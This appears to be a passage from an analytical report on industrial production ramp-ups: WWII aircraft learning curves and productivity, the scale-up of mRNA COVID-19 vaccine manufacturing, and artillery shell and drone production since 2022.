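Managers were scarcer still. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each at the end of 1943, so they doubled in size about once a year. At that rate, at least half of a company's staff at the end of any year have worked there for less than twelve months. The same is true of its supervisors unless it promotes very quickly from within. Branch plants hundreds of miles from head office needed their own managers, and the armed forces were recruiting the same people.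 Some engineers left established firms to start their own businesses because their skills had become so valuable.

According to a study quoted in the official history, one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion was the time needed to enlarge these management teams and get them working together. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, blamed late deliveries mainly on bad management. The army replied that the cause was a shortage of materials, which is what the manufacturers had been telling it.

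The army was partly right, since aluminium was scarce until that summer. But government officials complained that the aircraft companies ordered metal at the wrong time and hoarded it, so some of the shortages on the factory floor were management failures. The army itself had insisted more than once that companies replace their executives. Managers are also the hardest input to get faster by spending more, because a company can order a thousand lathes in an afternoon but needs years to develop a thousand experienced managers. An AI that could manage a factory would be valuable in a ramp-up partly because firms could copy it instead of waiting for managers to gain experience.

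### Aircraft plants that were running out of room

The aircraft programme recorded the labour that went into each plane, including subcontracted work. The table gives labour hours per aircraft for seven models, each at a single plant.

| Aircraft | Plant | January 1943 | January 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber | Boeing, Seattle | 35,400 | 18,600 | −47% |
| B-24 bomber | Consolidated, San Diego | 24,800 | 14,500 | −42% |
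| B-25 bomber | North American, Inglewood | 14,800 | 10,700 | −28% |
| C-46 transport | Curtiss, Buffalo | 113,000 | 49,500 | −56% |
| C-54 transport | Douglas, Santa Monica | 142,100 | 62,600 | −56% |
| P-38 fighter | Lockheed, Burbank | 14,800 | 9,600 | −35% |
| P-47 fighter | Republic, Farmingdale | 22,200 | 9,100 | −59% |

Much of the variation fits a learning curve. The two transports were the newest to large-scale production and took enormous amounts of labour in January 1943, so a year of output doubled their plants' cumulative total several times. The B-25 line at Inglewood had been running for much longer and had less room to improve.

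But the same figures would appear if the government gave the most orders to the plants that were improving fastest. Wartime officials did try to send work to firms they expected to deliver quickly, so a plant's experience could be a result of its efficiency as well as a cause. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) finds clear signs of this reverse causation in traditional learning-curve estimates for the aircraft industry.

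Ilzetzki's data cover 61 plants and 83 models, and include monthly reports of the hours spent on the last plane each line delivered. To separate cause from effect, he used the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. The army's demand for fighters in a given month probably depended on the state of the war and had little to do with the efficiency of any one fighter plant. The method could still mislead if better techniques spread through all the fighter plants at the same time, which the shipyard evidence suggests is possible.

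In this test, each extra 1 per cent of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of 1 per cent. If that held for a doubling of demand, which is much further than the estimate strictly allows, productivity would rise by 26 per cent and the plant would need 59 per cent more labour and capital. A 20 per cent learning curve implies almost the same increase in labour.

In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60 to 100 per cent faster at plants that were already close to their limits than at other plants. Ilzetzki judged how close a plant was to its limits from the number of shifts it ran, the hours each person worked, and the state of the local labour market. A plant with an idle night shift can meet a new order by opening that shift, but one already running around the clock has to find a better method. The constrained plants were the most likely to adopt assembly lines.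 They also sent an extra 10 per cent of their production hours to subcontractors within six months of a rise in demand, whereas plants with room to spare did not subcontract more.

A manufacturer who estimates that a full plant can't make any more is probably right about the plant's present methods, but the wartime plants already running at capacity improved the most. Unlike an ordinary firm, they had a guaranteed buyer who paid for their experiments.

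### Why manufacturing as a whole became less productive

While these plants were improving so fast, American manufacturing as a whole became less productive, as Field's study of the rubber shortage reported. Field (2023) calculates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. Between 1941 and 1945 it fell by 5.1 per cent a year, a total of nearly a fifth in four years. It had risen by about 3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

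The two sets of findings are compatible because they measure different things. Ilzetzki followed a single model on a single line, so the figures start once the line is making that model. Field's figures cover all of manufacturing, including the months when car plants were removing old machines, workers at tank plants were learning the job, or lines stood idle for lack of copper.

*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field 2025) uses two bombers to show how an economy can become less productive even though costs fall in almost every month. In its example, an economy makes only B-24s, at a steadily falling cost, and then stops to install new tools for the B-29. The B-29 costs far more at first, and then its cost falls too. Whether the economy ends up less productive depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average,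 so there was no loss if it was worth three B-24s. If it was worth only two, each dollar spent on bombers bought a third less after the switch.

Nobody can determine that exchange rate from market prices, because the government was the only buyer. Field reports that the Commerce Department's wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat. The economist Robert Gordon is not convinced that productivity fell. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, years when factories made mostly civilian goods.

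That comparison also has a weakness for judging a ramp-up. Labour productivity hardly changed between the two years, so total factor productivity fell almost entirely because more capital was counted, including the factories and machines the government had paid for. Much of that equipment was built for weapons that nobody wanted by 1948. The result is good evidence that the war left industry with little lasting benefit, but weaker evidence of how efficiently people worked in 1943. Field's figures for the war years measure that efficiency directly, though Field treats them as less certain.

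Even so, the wartime fall in productivity is plausible, given the hoarding, the stoppages and the loss of rubber imports. Weapons output could still rise sharply because the government put far more labour, capital and materials into it. The Liberty ship and aircraft curves can help forecast output of a single product given top priority. Field's numbers are a better starting point for estimating the growth of all industry at once, since every sector would be changing over and competing for materials at the same time.

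The learning was also hard to carry forward because most of it concerned particular products, many of which the United States stopped making during the war or soon after. A robot maker that redesigned its product every year would likewise lose some of what it had learned each time.

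## Multiplying small production lines: mRNA vaccines in 2020 and 2021

The companies that made the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 had months to raise output, rather than the years the Liberty yards had to get faster at building one ship. They did it mainly by running many copies of a small production line at once.

Older vaccines usually contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one, which manufacturers grow in eggs or living cells. An mRNA vaccine carries short-lived genetic instructions that the body's cells follow to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. The first two came from Pfizer, a large American drug company working with the German biotechnology firm BioNTech, and from Moderna, an American start-up that had never brought a product to market. No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine before 2020, and no plant in the world had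 made mRNA on the scale needed, according to a virologist interviewed for Scientific American's *New COVID Vaccines Need Absurd Amounts of Material and Labor*.

### From DNA template to vial

| Step | What happens | Had anyone run it at this scale? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA template | Bacteria multiply the DNA that encodes the message | Yes, bacterial fermentation is an old industry |
| mRNA synthesis | An enzyme copies the DNA into mRNA, in two to six hours | No |
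| Purification | Filters and columns remove the enzymes, the DNA and broken strands | The equipment was familiar, but not for this much mRNA |
| Lipid nanoparticles | A mixer wraps the mRNA in tiny particles made of four fats | No |
| Filling | Machines fill, cap and label glass vials | Yes, but not for a vaccine that needs storage at about −70°C |
| Testing and release | Laboratories run more than 40 tests on each lot before it ships | The routine was familiar, but many of the tests were new |

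Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, traced where each production step took place. Pfizer made the DNA for its vaccine in Missouri, used it to make mRNA in Massachusetts, and mixed and bottled the vaccine in Michigan. BioNTech also made mRNA at Mainz in Germany, which a Pfizer plant at Puurs in Belgium made into finished vaccine.

Synthesizing mRNA was new but fairly easy. Zoltán Kis, a chemical engineer then at Imperial College London, told Chemistry World that the reaction has few ingredients and no living cells. Making AstraZeneca's vaccine, by contrast, meant growing human cells for eight weeks, and their yields can vary even under the same conditions. An mRNA reactor holds only 30 to 50 litres, compared with about 2,000 for a cell-culture reactor, so several lines can fit into an ordinary drug plant.

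### Why the makers copied the mixer

The mixing step joins two streams of liquid, one of mRNA in water and one of lipids (fats) dissolved in ethanol. The lipids don't dissolve in water, so they clump into particles when the streams meet, trapping the mRNA inside. The size of the particles depends on how quickly the liquids mix, which depends on the channel's width and the flow speed. A wider channel mixes the liquids more slowly and may produce different particles.

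The clinical trials had tested vaccine particles made in small mixers, so a company that switched to a large mixer would have had to show that it was still making the same vaccine. Pfizer therefore kept the inside dimensions of its mixer and ran up to eight sets of pumps and mixers on one line, under a single controller. It did enlarge the synthesis step, from half a litre in the laboratory to 40 litres and then 128. Copying a small mixer avoids the risk that a bigger one behaves differently, but the company has to buy, adjust and maintain eight pumps when one might have been enough.

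Both Kis and the drug chemist Derek Lowe thought mixing limited the rate of the whole process. Kis and Rizvi modelled a line in which a batch takes about 59 hours in *How to Make Enough Vaccine for the World in One Year*, a report for the American campaign group Public Citizen. The line can start a new batch every 22 hours, because one batch can be synthesised while another is mixed. Mixing occupies its equipment for 19 of those 22 hours, including set-up and cleaning, so a faster synthesis reaction would barely increase output.

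In the model, output also depends heavily on the amount of mRNA in a dose. To make eight billion doses in six months, Moderna's vaccine, at 100 micrograms per dose, would need 55 lines. Pfizer's, at 30, would need 17, and a candidate from the German firm CureVac, at 12, would need seven. Using a dose 70 per cent smaller than Moderna's raised Pfizer's capacity as much as tripling its factories would have. A smaller dose helps only if it works, and CureVac's vaccine did badly in its main trial. That vaccine also used a different form of mRNA, so the small dose may not explain the result.

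Kis and Rizvi assume that 30 per cent of the mRNA is lost in purification, 20 per cent in mixing and the steps after it, and 5 per cent in filling, so 53 per cent survives (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95). Their report mistakenly gives 53 per cent as the loss. A higher yield at any of these steps would therefore have produced more doses from the same scarce ingredients.

The model's figures for output per line are probably optimistic. A Moderna line in the model makes about 145 million doses in six months. Lonza, the Swiss contract manufacturer that made most of Moderna's mRNA, expected 300 million doses a year from three new lines, about a third of the modelled rate per line. The lines may have differed in size, but the model assumes a process that runs smoothly, which leaves out much of what slows down a new plant.

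### From the virus's genetic sequence to three billion doses

China shared the virus's genetic sequence in early January 2020, and the two programmes then moved at almost the same pace.

| Date | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | | Shipped its first clinical batch on the 24th |
| March to April 2020 | Became partners on 17 March, first volunteers in April | First volunteers in March |
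| May 2020 | Pfizer set aside $150 million to clear space in four plants | Signed with Lonza on the 1st |
| July to August 2020 | US order for 100 million doses | US order for 100 million doses |
| Autumn 2020 | Trouble scaling up, and a lower target for the year | Lonza's New Hampshire plant began large-scale production by the end of the year |
| December 2020 | Authorised in Britain on the 2nd and the US on the 11th | Authorised in the US on the 18th |
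| End of February 2021 | 48 million doses from US plants | 55 million doses from US plants |
| End of March 2021 | Over 90 million | Over 90 million |
| End of 2021 | About 600 million from US plants, over 2.3 billion worldwide | About 300 million from US plants |

The dose counts come from *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022) and cover doses that had been delivered to a country. Pfizer's own total for 2021 is higher, at three billion doses manufactured.

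The lead time depends on what counts as an acceptable unit. Moderna had a batch fit for a clinical trial within about seven weeks of the release of the virus's genetic sequence. Companies needed a regulator's authorization to supply the public, so the lead time to the first usable commercial dose was eight and a half months for Pfizer and BioNTech, counted from their partnership, and seven and a half for Moderna, counted from its contract with Lonza. The average new aircraft plant in the Second World War took eighteen months, but that included constructing the building.

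In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech cut the number of doses they expected to make that year from 100 million to 50 million. Pfizer said that some early batches of raw materials had failed to meet its standards. Its supply chain chief, Tanya Alcorn, told Scientific American that "a bit of a scale-up issue in early fall" had been resolved, and that the new components for the lipid particles were a limiting factor.

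The forecasts for 2021 were wrong in the opposite direction. Taylor (2021), in *What the manufacturing landscape can tell us now*, collected the makers' projections for that year. Pfizer-BioNTech's rose from 1.3 billion doses in January to 2.5 billion in March and 3 billion in May. Over the same months, AstraZeneca's fell from 3 billion to 2.1 billion, and Novavax, which used a more traditional method, cut its projection from 1.5 billion to 580 million. The three projections added up to 5.8 billion doses in January and about 5.7 billion in May, so the total barely changed even though each company's projection changed greatly.

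Dividing Pfizer-BioNTech's three billion doses in 2021 by its 2020 target of 50 million gives an annual multiplier of 60 and a doubling time of two months. These figures have the same fault as those for early rubber production, because vaccine production had barely begun in 2020. Deliveries from American plants, calculated from Bown's totals, are more useful.

| Period | Pfizer and Moderna doses from US plants | Average per month |
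|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2020 to end of February 2021 | 103 million | 40 million |
| March 2021 | About 77 million | 77 million |
| April to June 2021 | About 180 million | 60 million |
| July to December 2021 | About 540 million | 90 million |

Daily output roughly doubled in the two months to mid-March and then levelled off, averaging only about a sixth more in the second half of the year than in March. The apparent dip in spring may not be real, because the June total counts doses supplied to the United States and may leave out exports. Pfizer-BioNTech's growth after March came mostly from Europe, where plants made nearly three times as many of its doses that year as American plants did.

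Part of the early growth required no extra production. In January 2021 the European regulator accepted that a Pfizer vial held six doses, where the label had said five, which raised the number of doses counted per vial by 20 per cent. Pfizer's contracts were for doses, not vials, so it sent the European Union fewer vials.

### Why a batch took 110 days

Making a batch took days, but Pfizer needed about 110 days to get from the start of a batch to finished vaccine, because the material travelled between plants and laboratories had to test it at each stage. Under batch release rules, nothing could ship until every test had come back, and at BioNTech the tests took four to five weeks. One of Pfizer's lots could contain 3.6 million doses, so a single mistake could waste a lot of vaccine.

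Testing delays doses but doesn't limit how many a plant can make, because laboratories can test many batches at once. If a plant starts a batch every five days and each takes 110 days, it has 22 batches in progress. If each takes 60 days, it has 12. The shorter time gives a one-time gain of ten batches, but the plant still finishes one every five days.

A shorter delay is worth more while production is growing. The batches that come out today are the ones the plant started T days ago, when it was starting fewer. If starts double every D days, then cutting the delay by ΔT multiplies current output by

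2^(ΔT / D)

Pfizer reported in February 2021 that it was cutting the time to make a batch of vaccine from 110 days to 60. With batch starts doubling every 60 days, that cut alone would raise output by a factor of about 1.8. It may explain much of the doubling in output over one month that the company also reported that February. The gain disappears once production stops growing.

### What producing before approval saved

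Drug companies normally wait for the results of the last and largest trial before paying for a factory, because most candidate vaccines fail. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US Congress's watchdog agency, explains that developers work in sequence partly to limit their financial risk. In 2020 they produced at risk, meaning they built plants and made doses before they had the trial results, and would have had to throw the doses away if the trial had failed.

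Clinical trials and setting up production each took about eight months in 2020. Trials began in March and April, and the first large results came in November. Moderna signed a manufacturing agreement with Lonza in May and had authorised doses in December. Because the two overlapped, together they took little longer than either one alone.

Kis and Rizvi estimate that fitting mRNA lines into an existing plant takes five to six months, including validation, in which the plant makes several good batches in a row to satisfy the regulator. Ordinary production then takes up to 110 days to yield its first doses. If a maker had waited until the day of authorisation to order its equipment, its first doses would have arrived sometime between June and September 2021, depending on how much of the validation output was usable. By the end of June, Pfizer and Moderna had in fact supplied the United States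 with more than 360 million doses.

Producing at risk therefore saved about six to nine months. Faster trials saved more time, but they don't help forecast machine production. Before COVID-19, no new vaccine had completed its clinical trials in under four years. GAO found that the developers overlapped trial phases with one another and with animal studies. *Resilience in the Vaccine Supply Chain*, a later review, reports that development took ten months, compared with a historical average of over ten years.

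The gamble was clearly worthwhile by the test applied earlier to Hanford. Suppose a $1.5 billion order had an 80 per cent chance of being wasted and would bring the vaccine six months sooner if it succeeded. The order would be worthwhile if getting the vaccine a month earlier was worth more than $1 billion, and the pandemic was costing the world economy trillions.

### Advance purchases and priority orders

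Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US defence and health departments, took on much of this risk. It chose six vaccines based on three technologies, and one of its criteria was that a company could show it would be able to make 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. Bown puts its 2020 contracts at $18 billion and cites economists' estimates that the government should have spent more than three times as much, on 27 candidates. By the end of 2021, only the two mRNA vaccines had been delivered on the scale hoped for. American regulators had still not authorised three of the other four, and contamination at a factory had ruined much of the output of the fourth.

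The two contracts divided the risk differently. The government paid Moderna as it reached milestones and bought 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. Pfizer agreed to $19.50 a dose and took no money until it delivered authorised vaccine. It risked up to $2 billion of its own money, which few start-ups could have done. Pfizer's partner BioNTech also had public money, including a German grant of €375 million.

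Moderna had only a small plant for trial batches, so it depended on contract manufacturers, firms that make other companies' drugs for a fee. Lonza made the mRNA, CordenPharma made the lipids, and Catalent and the Spanish firm Rovi filled the vials. The American government helped pay for Lonza's lines in New Hampshire, which were in large-scale production before the end of 2020. Lonza's Swiss lines, apparently without a similar subsidy, had not yet produced any vaccine in early January 2021. Lonza used the same process at both sites, so this comparison is about as close as the episode comes to an experiment on the effect of subsidies, though other differences between the sites may have contributed.

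The government also gave vaccine orders priority ratings under the Defense Production Act of 1950. These worked much like the wartime ratings, and contractors passed them down to their suppliers. Because of the ratings, Catalent broke an agreement to bottle Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, to make room for COVID-19 vaccines. This shifted existing capacity from one product to another, and nobody has counted how many other products were displaced.

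Pfizer turned down a priority rating in July 2020, but by December it was short of about nine specialised products and was asking for a rating. It received one on 22 December, and in February 2021 the government extended it to filling pumps and filtration equipment. Not having the rating may have limited Pfizer's output in 2020, but a rating would not have helped with raw materials that failed their tests.

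The ratings had the same weakness as those of 1941, because five of the six makers held the same grade from 2020 and competed for some of the same supplies. Army officers talked almost daily with the equipment supplier MilliporeSigma about who should get what, and had to decide without knowing which vaccines regulators would authorise.

### Lipids, filters, bags and people

The quantities were tiny compared with those of wartime industry. Kis and Rizvi calculate that eight billion doses of Moderna's vaccine would need less than a tonne of mRNA and about 20 tonnes of lipids. But hardly anyone had made these substances beyond research amounts, and *Unpacking the mRNA Supply Chain* notes that the main ingredients still come from a limited number of suppliers.

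| Input | How the shortage appeared | What the makers or governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Lipids | Pfizer named them as a limiting factor in late 2020 | Pfizer began making some itself, and BioNTech hired more suppliers |
| Filters and filtration pumps | Pfizer cleaned and reused special filters | Priority for Pfizer's filtration equipment from February 2021 |
| Disposable bags that line reactors | One supplier quoted 16 to 18 weeks, and its customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months | A $32 million grant to the supplier Cytiva for bags and other equipment |
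| Skilled staff | Moderna's chief executive called people the bottleneck in spring 2021 | Lonza tried to borrow specialists from other Swiss companies |

Supply delays also made the ramp-up harder. One plant waited four to twelve weeks for materials that normally shipped within a week, according to FDAnews' *Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing*.

Bown and Bollyky leave mostly open whether different policies would have brought doses sooner. They have no doubt that governments were right to back more vaccines than they needed, but they are more critical of how governments supported input suppliers. The United States subsidised some suppliers, but probably too few and too little, and most other governments subsidised none. Makers of bags and filters had little reason to expand without subsidies, since demand would collapse when the pandemic ended. In a later analysis,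 Bown adds that the priority rules weakened this incentive further by stopping suppliers from charging more for rated orders.

Advance orders like those the Defense Plant Corporation placed for machine tools would probably have been the cheapest way to get more filters and bags, and so more doses, in 2021. Ordering lipids in advance would have been harder, because in October 2020 officials could not have known which ones would run short.

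Other measures look less certain. CureVac built a supply chain for a billion doses, and nobody reused it after the company's vaccine failed its trial in June 2021. Officials could have moved that capacity to a working vaccine, but only after the trial results were known. Bown also thinks the United States may have missed a chance in early 2021 to pay Pfizer and Moderna to expand production for the rest of the world. American plants made about a billion doses of all vaccines that year, compared with more than 2.5 billion in Europe. The government could not legally force the companies to expand, because a supplier only has to accept rated orders up to what it sold in the previous two years, so it would have had to offer money to firms that were already making very large profits.

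### The dispute over technology transfer

Kis and Rizvi argue that the companies should have shared their methods with many more factories. Their plan for Moderna's vaccine called for 14 existing plants, 4,620 workers and $23 billion to make eight billion doses in a year. It allowed six months to fit out the plants and six to produce the doses. Their best evidence is a plant at Marburg in Germany, which BioNTech bought in September 2020. Its 300 staff had made cancer drugs and had never worked with mRNA, but they were making vaccine by February 2021. By the spring of 2021, 19 manufacturers in Africa, Asia and Latin America had told the World Health Organization that they wanted to make mRNA vaccines.

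Uğur Şahin, the head of BioNTech, said in January 2021 that there were no "unused, specialized factories" ready to make the vaccine to the necessary quality. A few months later, Moderna complained of a shortage of skilled workers. Both companies were explaining their own shortages rather than responding to this plan, but their explanations apply to it. Every new plant would also have needed the same lipids and filters. Pfizer's process used about 280 components from 86 suppliers in 19 countries.

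Marburg weakens Şahin's claim, because it shows that a drug plant could switch within six months. But it was an unusually good case, since the plant was already certified and BioNTech owned it and could staff it with its own experts. The evidence from AstraZeneca, which licensed its vaccine widely, is mixed. Many of its partners started late or produced little, and Taylor thinks that Pfizer and Moderna benefited from not having to manage ten or fifteen such transfers. However, its partner the Serum Institute of India, which signed up in June 2020 and was already the world's largest vaccine maker, made about 40 per cent more doses in 2021 than all the vaccine plants in the United States.

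The timing of a transfer was probably decisive. Transfers that began in mid-2020, to experienced manufacturers and with extra money for lipids and filters, might well have added hundreds of millions of mRNA doses in 2021. Transfers that began in May 2021 could have added little before 2022, and Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna already projected a combined seven billion doses for that year. These later transfers would still have placed factories in countries that were among the last to receive doses.

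### Earlier research and spare plants

Idle plants contributed very little. Pfizer made room by moving some of its existing medicines to outside contractors. Since 2012 the United States had paid to keep some vaccine capacity in reserve, including a plant run by Emergent BioSolutions in Maryland. Emergent made the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines there, but its staff were not practised at making two new vaccines at once, and one contaminated the other. The plant stopped production for four months in 2021, and about 300 million doses were lost to contamination or expiry.

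Earlier research mattered far more. Moderna developed its vaccine with government scientists, and BioNTech licensed lipid technology from the Canadian firm Acuitas. Experience with mRNA did not guarantee success. Of the three leading mRNA developers, CureVac did not succeed, but Moderna and BioNTech did, while Merck and Sanofi, with much longer histories in vaccines, were struggling.

The research also affects which date the lead time should be measured from. In August 2018, Pfizer and BioNTech agreed to work together on an mRNA flu vaccine. The lead time from that agreement to an authorised COVID-19 vaccine was 28 months, more than three times the lead time from March 2020.

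## Finding the slowest input: artillery shells and drones since 2022

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's allies had to make far more 155 mm artillery shells, the standard round for Western heavy guns. Ukraine began building small attack drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Drone production started in workshops and grew to more than two million a year, while the United States spent billions of dollars on shell plants and fell almost two-thirds short of its target.

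An outsider can look for the binding input by working out how many finished units each input could support and taking the smallest answer:

Q = min(C₁/a₁, C₂/a₂, …, Cₙ/aₙ)

where Q is monthly output, C is the monthly supply of an input, and a is the amount of it in each unit. Suppose the forges can make 50,000 shell bodies a month, the explosives plants can supply 80,000 shells and the filling plants can fill 70,000. Output is then 50,000, and new forges can add at most 20,000 before the filling plants become the limit.

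### American output against its targets

The U.S. Army made about 14,000 shells a month before the invasion and set out to reach 100,000 by October 2025. In 2023 it made more than 28,000 a month, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and officials expected 70,000 to 80,000 by the end of 2024. Output reached 40,000 around mid-2024 and stayed there.

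In June 2025 the Army still thought it would miss the October deadline by only a few months (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). A few weeks later it moved the date to mid-2026 (Minadeo, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, 2025). The Pentagon's inspector general put output in March 2026 at 36,000 shells (quoted in Altman, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, 2026).

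Output doubled about every 20 months until mid-2024, then stopped growing for more than a year and a half, so the doubling time over the whole period is about three years. The small drop from 40,000 to 36,000 may reflect a different way of counting, but it is a reason to trust the inspector's figure over the Army's announcements.

### Shell bodies, explosives and filling

One factory forges and machines a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. According to Army Times (2026), the inspector general called body production "the limiting factor" because the filling plants work faster. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

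| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly target | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | About 46,000 |

The four plants made about 10,000 more bodies than the Army made finished shells. Some bodies may have been in stock or gone to other customers, but the filling stage may also have limited output that month. The Army admitted that it had also missed its goal for filling capacity.

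Mesquite is the worst failure. The Army ordered the plant in November 2022 and spent $469 million on it. The contractor, General Dynamics, proposed to adapt machines designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the longer and heavier M795. Officials knew the process was unproven, but the machines were available and they expected adapting them to be quicker than ordering new ones. They gave General Dynamics the work without a competition. The company was missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, and by March 2026, 40 months after the order, it had not made one acceptable shell body.

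The Army thus took a risk like Hanford's, but without a backup method, and in March 2026 its officials still had no plan for replacing the missing 30,000 shell bodies. General Dynamics has since agreed to finish the plant partly with its own money. According to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites, the company will replace the machines from its Turkish partner, Repkon.

Explosives and propellant worried officials earlier in the ramp-up. In May 2024 an Army official said that starting up their production was still taking time despite the funding (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). The weakness predates the war. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020) cites a Pentagon review for 2018 which found that a sole American producer of explosives could not meet military demand and that foreign suppliers could not fill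 the gap. Explosives plants need large sites with widely spaced buildings, so a government can't easily convert a car factory to make them. The inspector's focus on shell bodies doesn't prove that explosives are now plentiful, because nobody has yet tried to fill 100,000 shells a month.

Shell-filling capacity has moved ahead of forging capacity. The Army opened a filling plant at Camden, Arkansas, designed to fill 50,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. Another at Parsons, Kansas, can fill 12,000 a month. The Army expects these two plants and an older one in Iowa to have a combined capacity of 140,000 a month by December 2027.

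There will not be enough shell bodies to use all of the filling capacity. If Scranton and Ingersoll reach their targets, the three working plants will make 71,000. Mesquite is now due to make 20,000, and new suppliers are to provide another 9,000 by December 2028. Even if all of this happens on time, the total will be 100,000, which would leave more than a quarter of the filling capacity idle. A government that announces the capacity of its newest plants can therefore appear to have solved a shortage when another input still limits production.

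### European shells

European officials report much faster growth, but their figures are harder to check. The European Union promised Ukraine a million shells by March 2024, but its budget commissioner said in an interview, reposted by Charter97 as *EU To Produce Up To 2 Million Shells For Ukraine Annually*, that it expected to deliver only about half of them on time. In 2025 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that Europe's capacity was six times what it had been two years earlier and would reach two million shells a year by December. These figures imply that capacity in 2023 was at most about 330,000 a year. Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold* reported the speech as a sixfold rise in output, but Rutte was describing capacity.

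In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that shell production had passed two million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026).

| Shells a month | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 14,000 | |
| 2023 | Over 28,000 | Capacity of at most 28,000 |
| Mid-2024 | 40,000 | |
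| Mid-2025 | 40,000 | Capacity somewhat below 167,000 |
| Early 2026 | 36,000 | Over 167,000 |

A sixfold rise in two years is about 2.4-fold a year, nearly as fast as the growth in American aircraft production by weight during the Second World War. Denain and Rivière estimate that American and European output together grew only 1.7-fold a year. The gap is probably due in part to the difference between European plants' capacity and their actual output. Deliveries to Ukraine are also a poor measure of output. The EU met its pledge to supply two million shells in 2025, but Kubilius had said in December 2024 that Europe bought most of the weapons it sent to Ukraine from abroad.

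Recent announcements also suggest that European growth is slowing or running late. In November 2026 the German company Rheinmetall cut its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026). The same month it warned investors that customers' acceptance of ammunition lots would probably be delayed. Makers of the proximity fuze also found many faults at the acceptance stage. Rheinmetall's planned factory in Ukraine faces closure after more than two and a half years without making a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

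### Orders placed before the crisis

As in 1940, manufacturers were reluctant to expand without assurance of lasting orders. In December 2024, nearly three years into the war, Kubilius said that European arms makers still lacked the long-term contracts they needed to expand (Diakonov 2024, *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*). France waited until November 2026 to order its main shell plant to raise output from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000, and the increase is not due until 2029 (Großwald 2026, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*). In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces need (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

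The best evidence on the effect of orders comes from missiles. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt 2025) compares four types of missile that the United States gave to Ukraine and then tried to produce faster.

| Missile | Orders before 2022 | Result by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger, against aircraft | No American order for 18 years | No new missiles expected before mid-2026 |
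| Javelin, against tanks | Barely enough to keep the line open | Output up 14% |
| GMLRS, a guided rocket | More than 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | Output up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor | More than 1,000 from 2015 to 2021, and a plant expansion from 2019 | Output more than doubled |

Money arrived quickly for all four. The Army signed a Stinger order within 20 days of receiving the funds, but some parts of the missile's seeker were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the workers who knew how to assemble Stingers by hand had retired.

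Loidolt concludes that orders before the crisis explain the differences but acknowledges that the four missiles are not a random sample. The Army also tends to order more of what it expects to need, so the earlier orders and the later growth may partly reflect the same priorities. Still, the Stinger case is hard to explain any other way, and it fits the American aircraft industry's head start from British and French orders.

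### Why drones could start in workshops

A small attack drone is mostly civilian parts, such as motors, batteries, cameras and radios, and workers can assemble one at a bench. According to Denain and Rivière, Ukraine's drone makers had no traditional factories at first. The calculation that shows a shortage of shell bodies shows no similar limit for drones. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, so two million drones with one camera each would use about 0.03 per cent of them. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short first if world drone output keeps rising, though propellers are fairly easy to make in larger numbers.

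Many drone parts come from China, whose government could stop their sale to Ukraine. A calculation of physical supply misses this risk because it includes parts that Ukraine might not be able to buy. A replacement industry would need its own plants and equipment. Attack drones also carry explosive, so a severe shortage of it could affect them as well as shells.

Workshops also suit a product that changes often. Russian jamming forces Ukrainian makers to keep changing their drones' radios. Because the makers have few special tools to scrap when a design changes, they avoid the losses that design changes caused Ford at Willow Run.

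The growth rate is less impressive than the total. Denain and Rivière estimate that worldwide production of such drones has grown by a factor of 1.3 a year since the war began, less than their figure for shells. The drone case is better evidence that production of some goods can grow without waiting for a factory than that it grows faster once it is large. The U.S. Army has been trying to use the same advantage by turning depots and arsenals into drone factories, but by October 2025 it was struggling to scale up (Judson 2025, *Army's big drone ambition runs into the hard part*).

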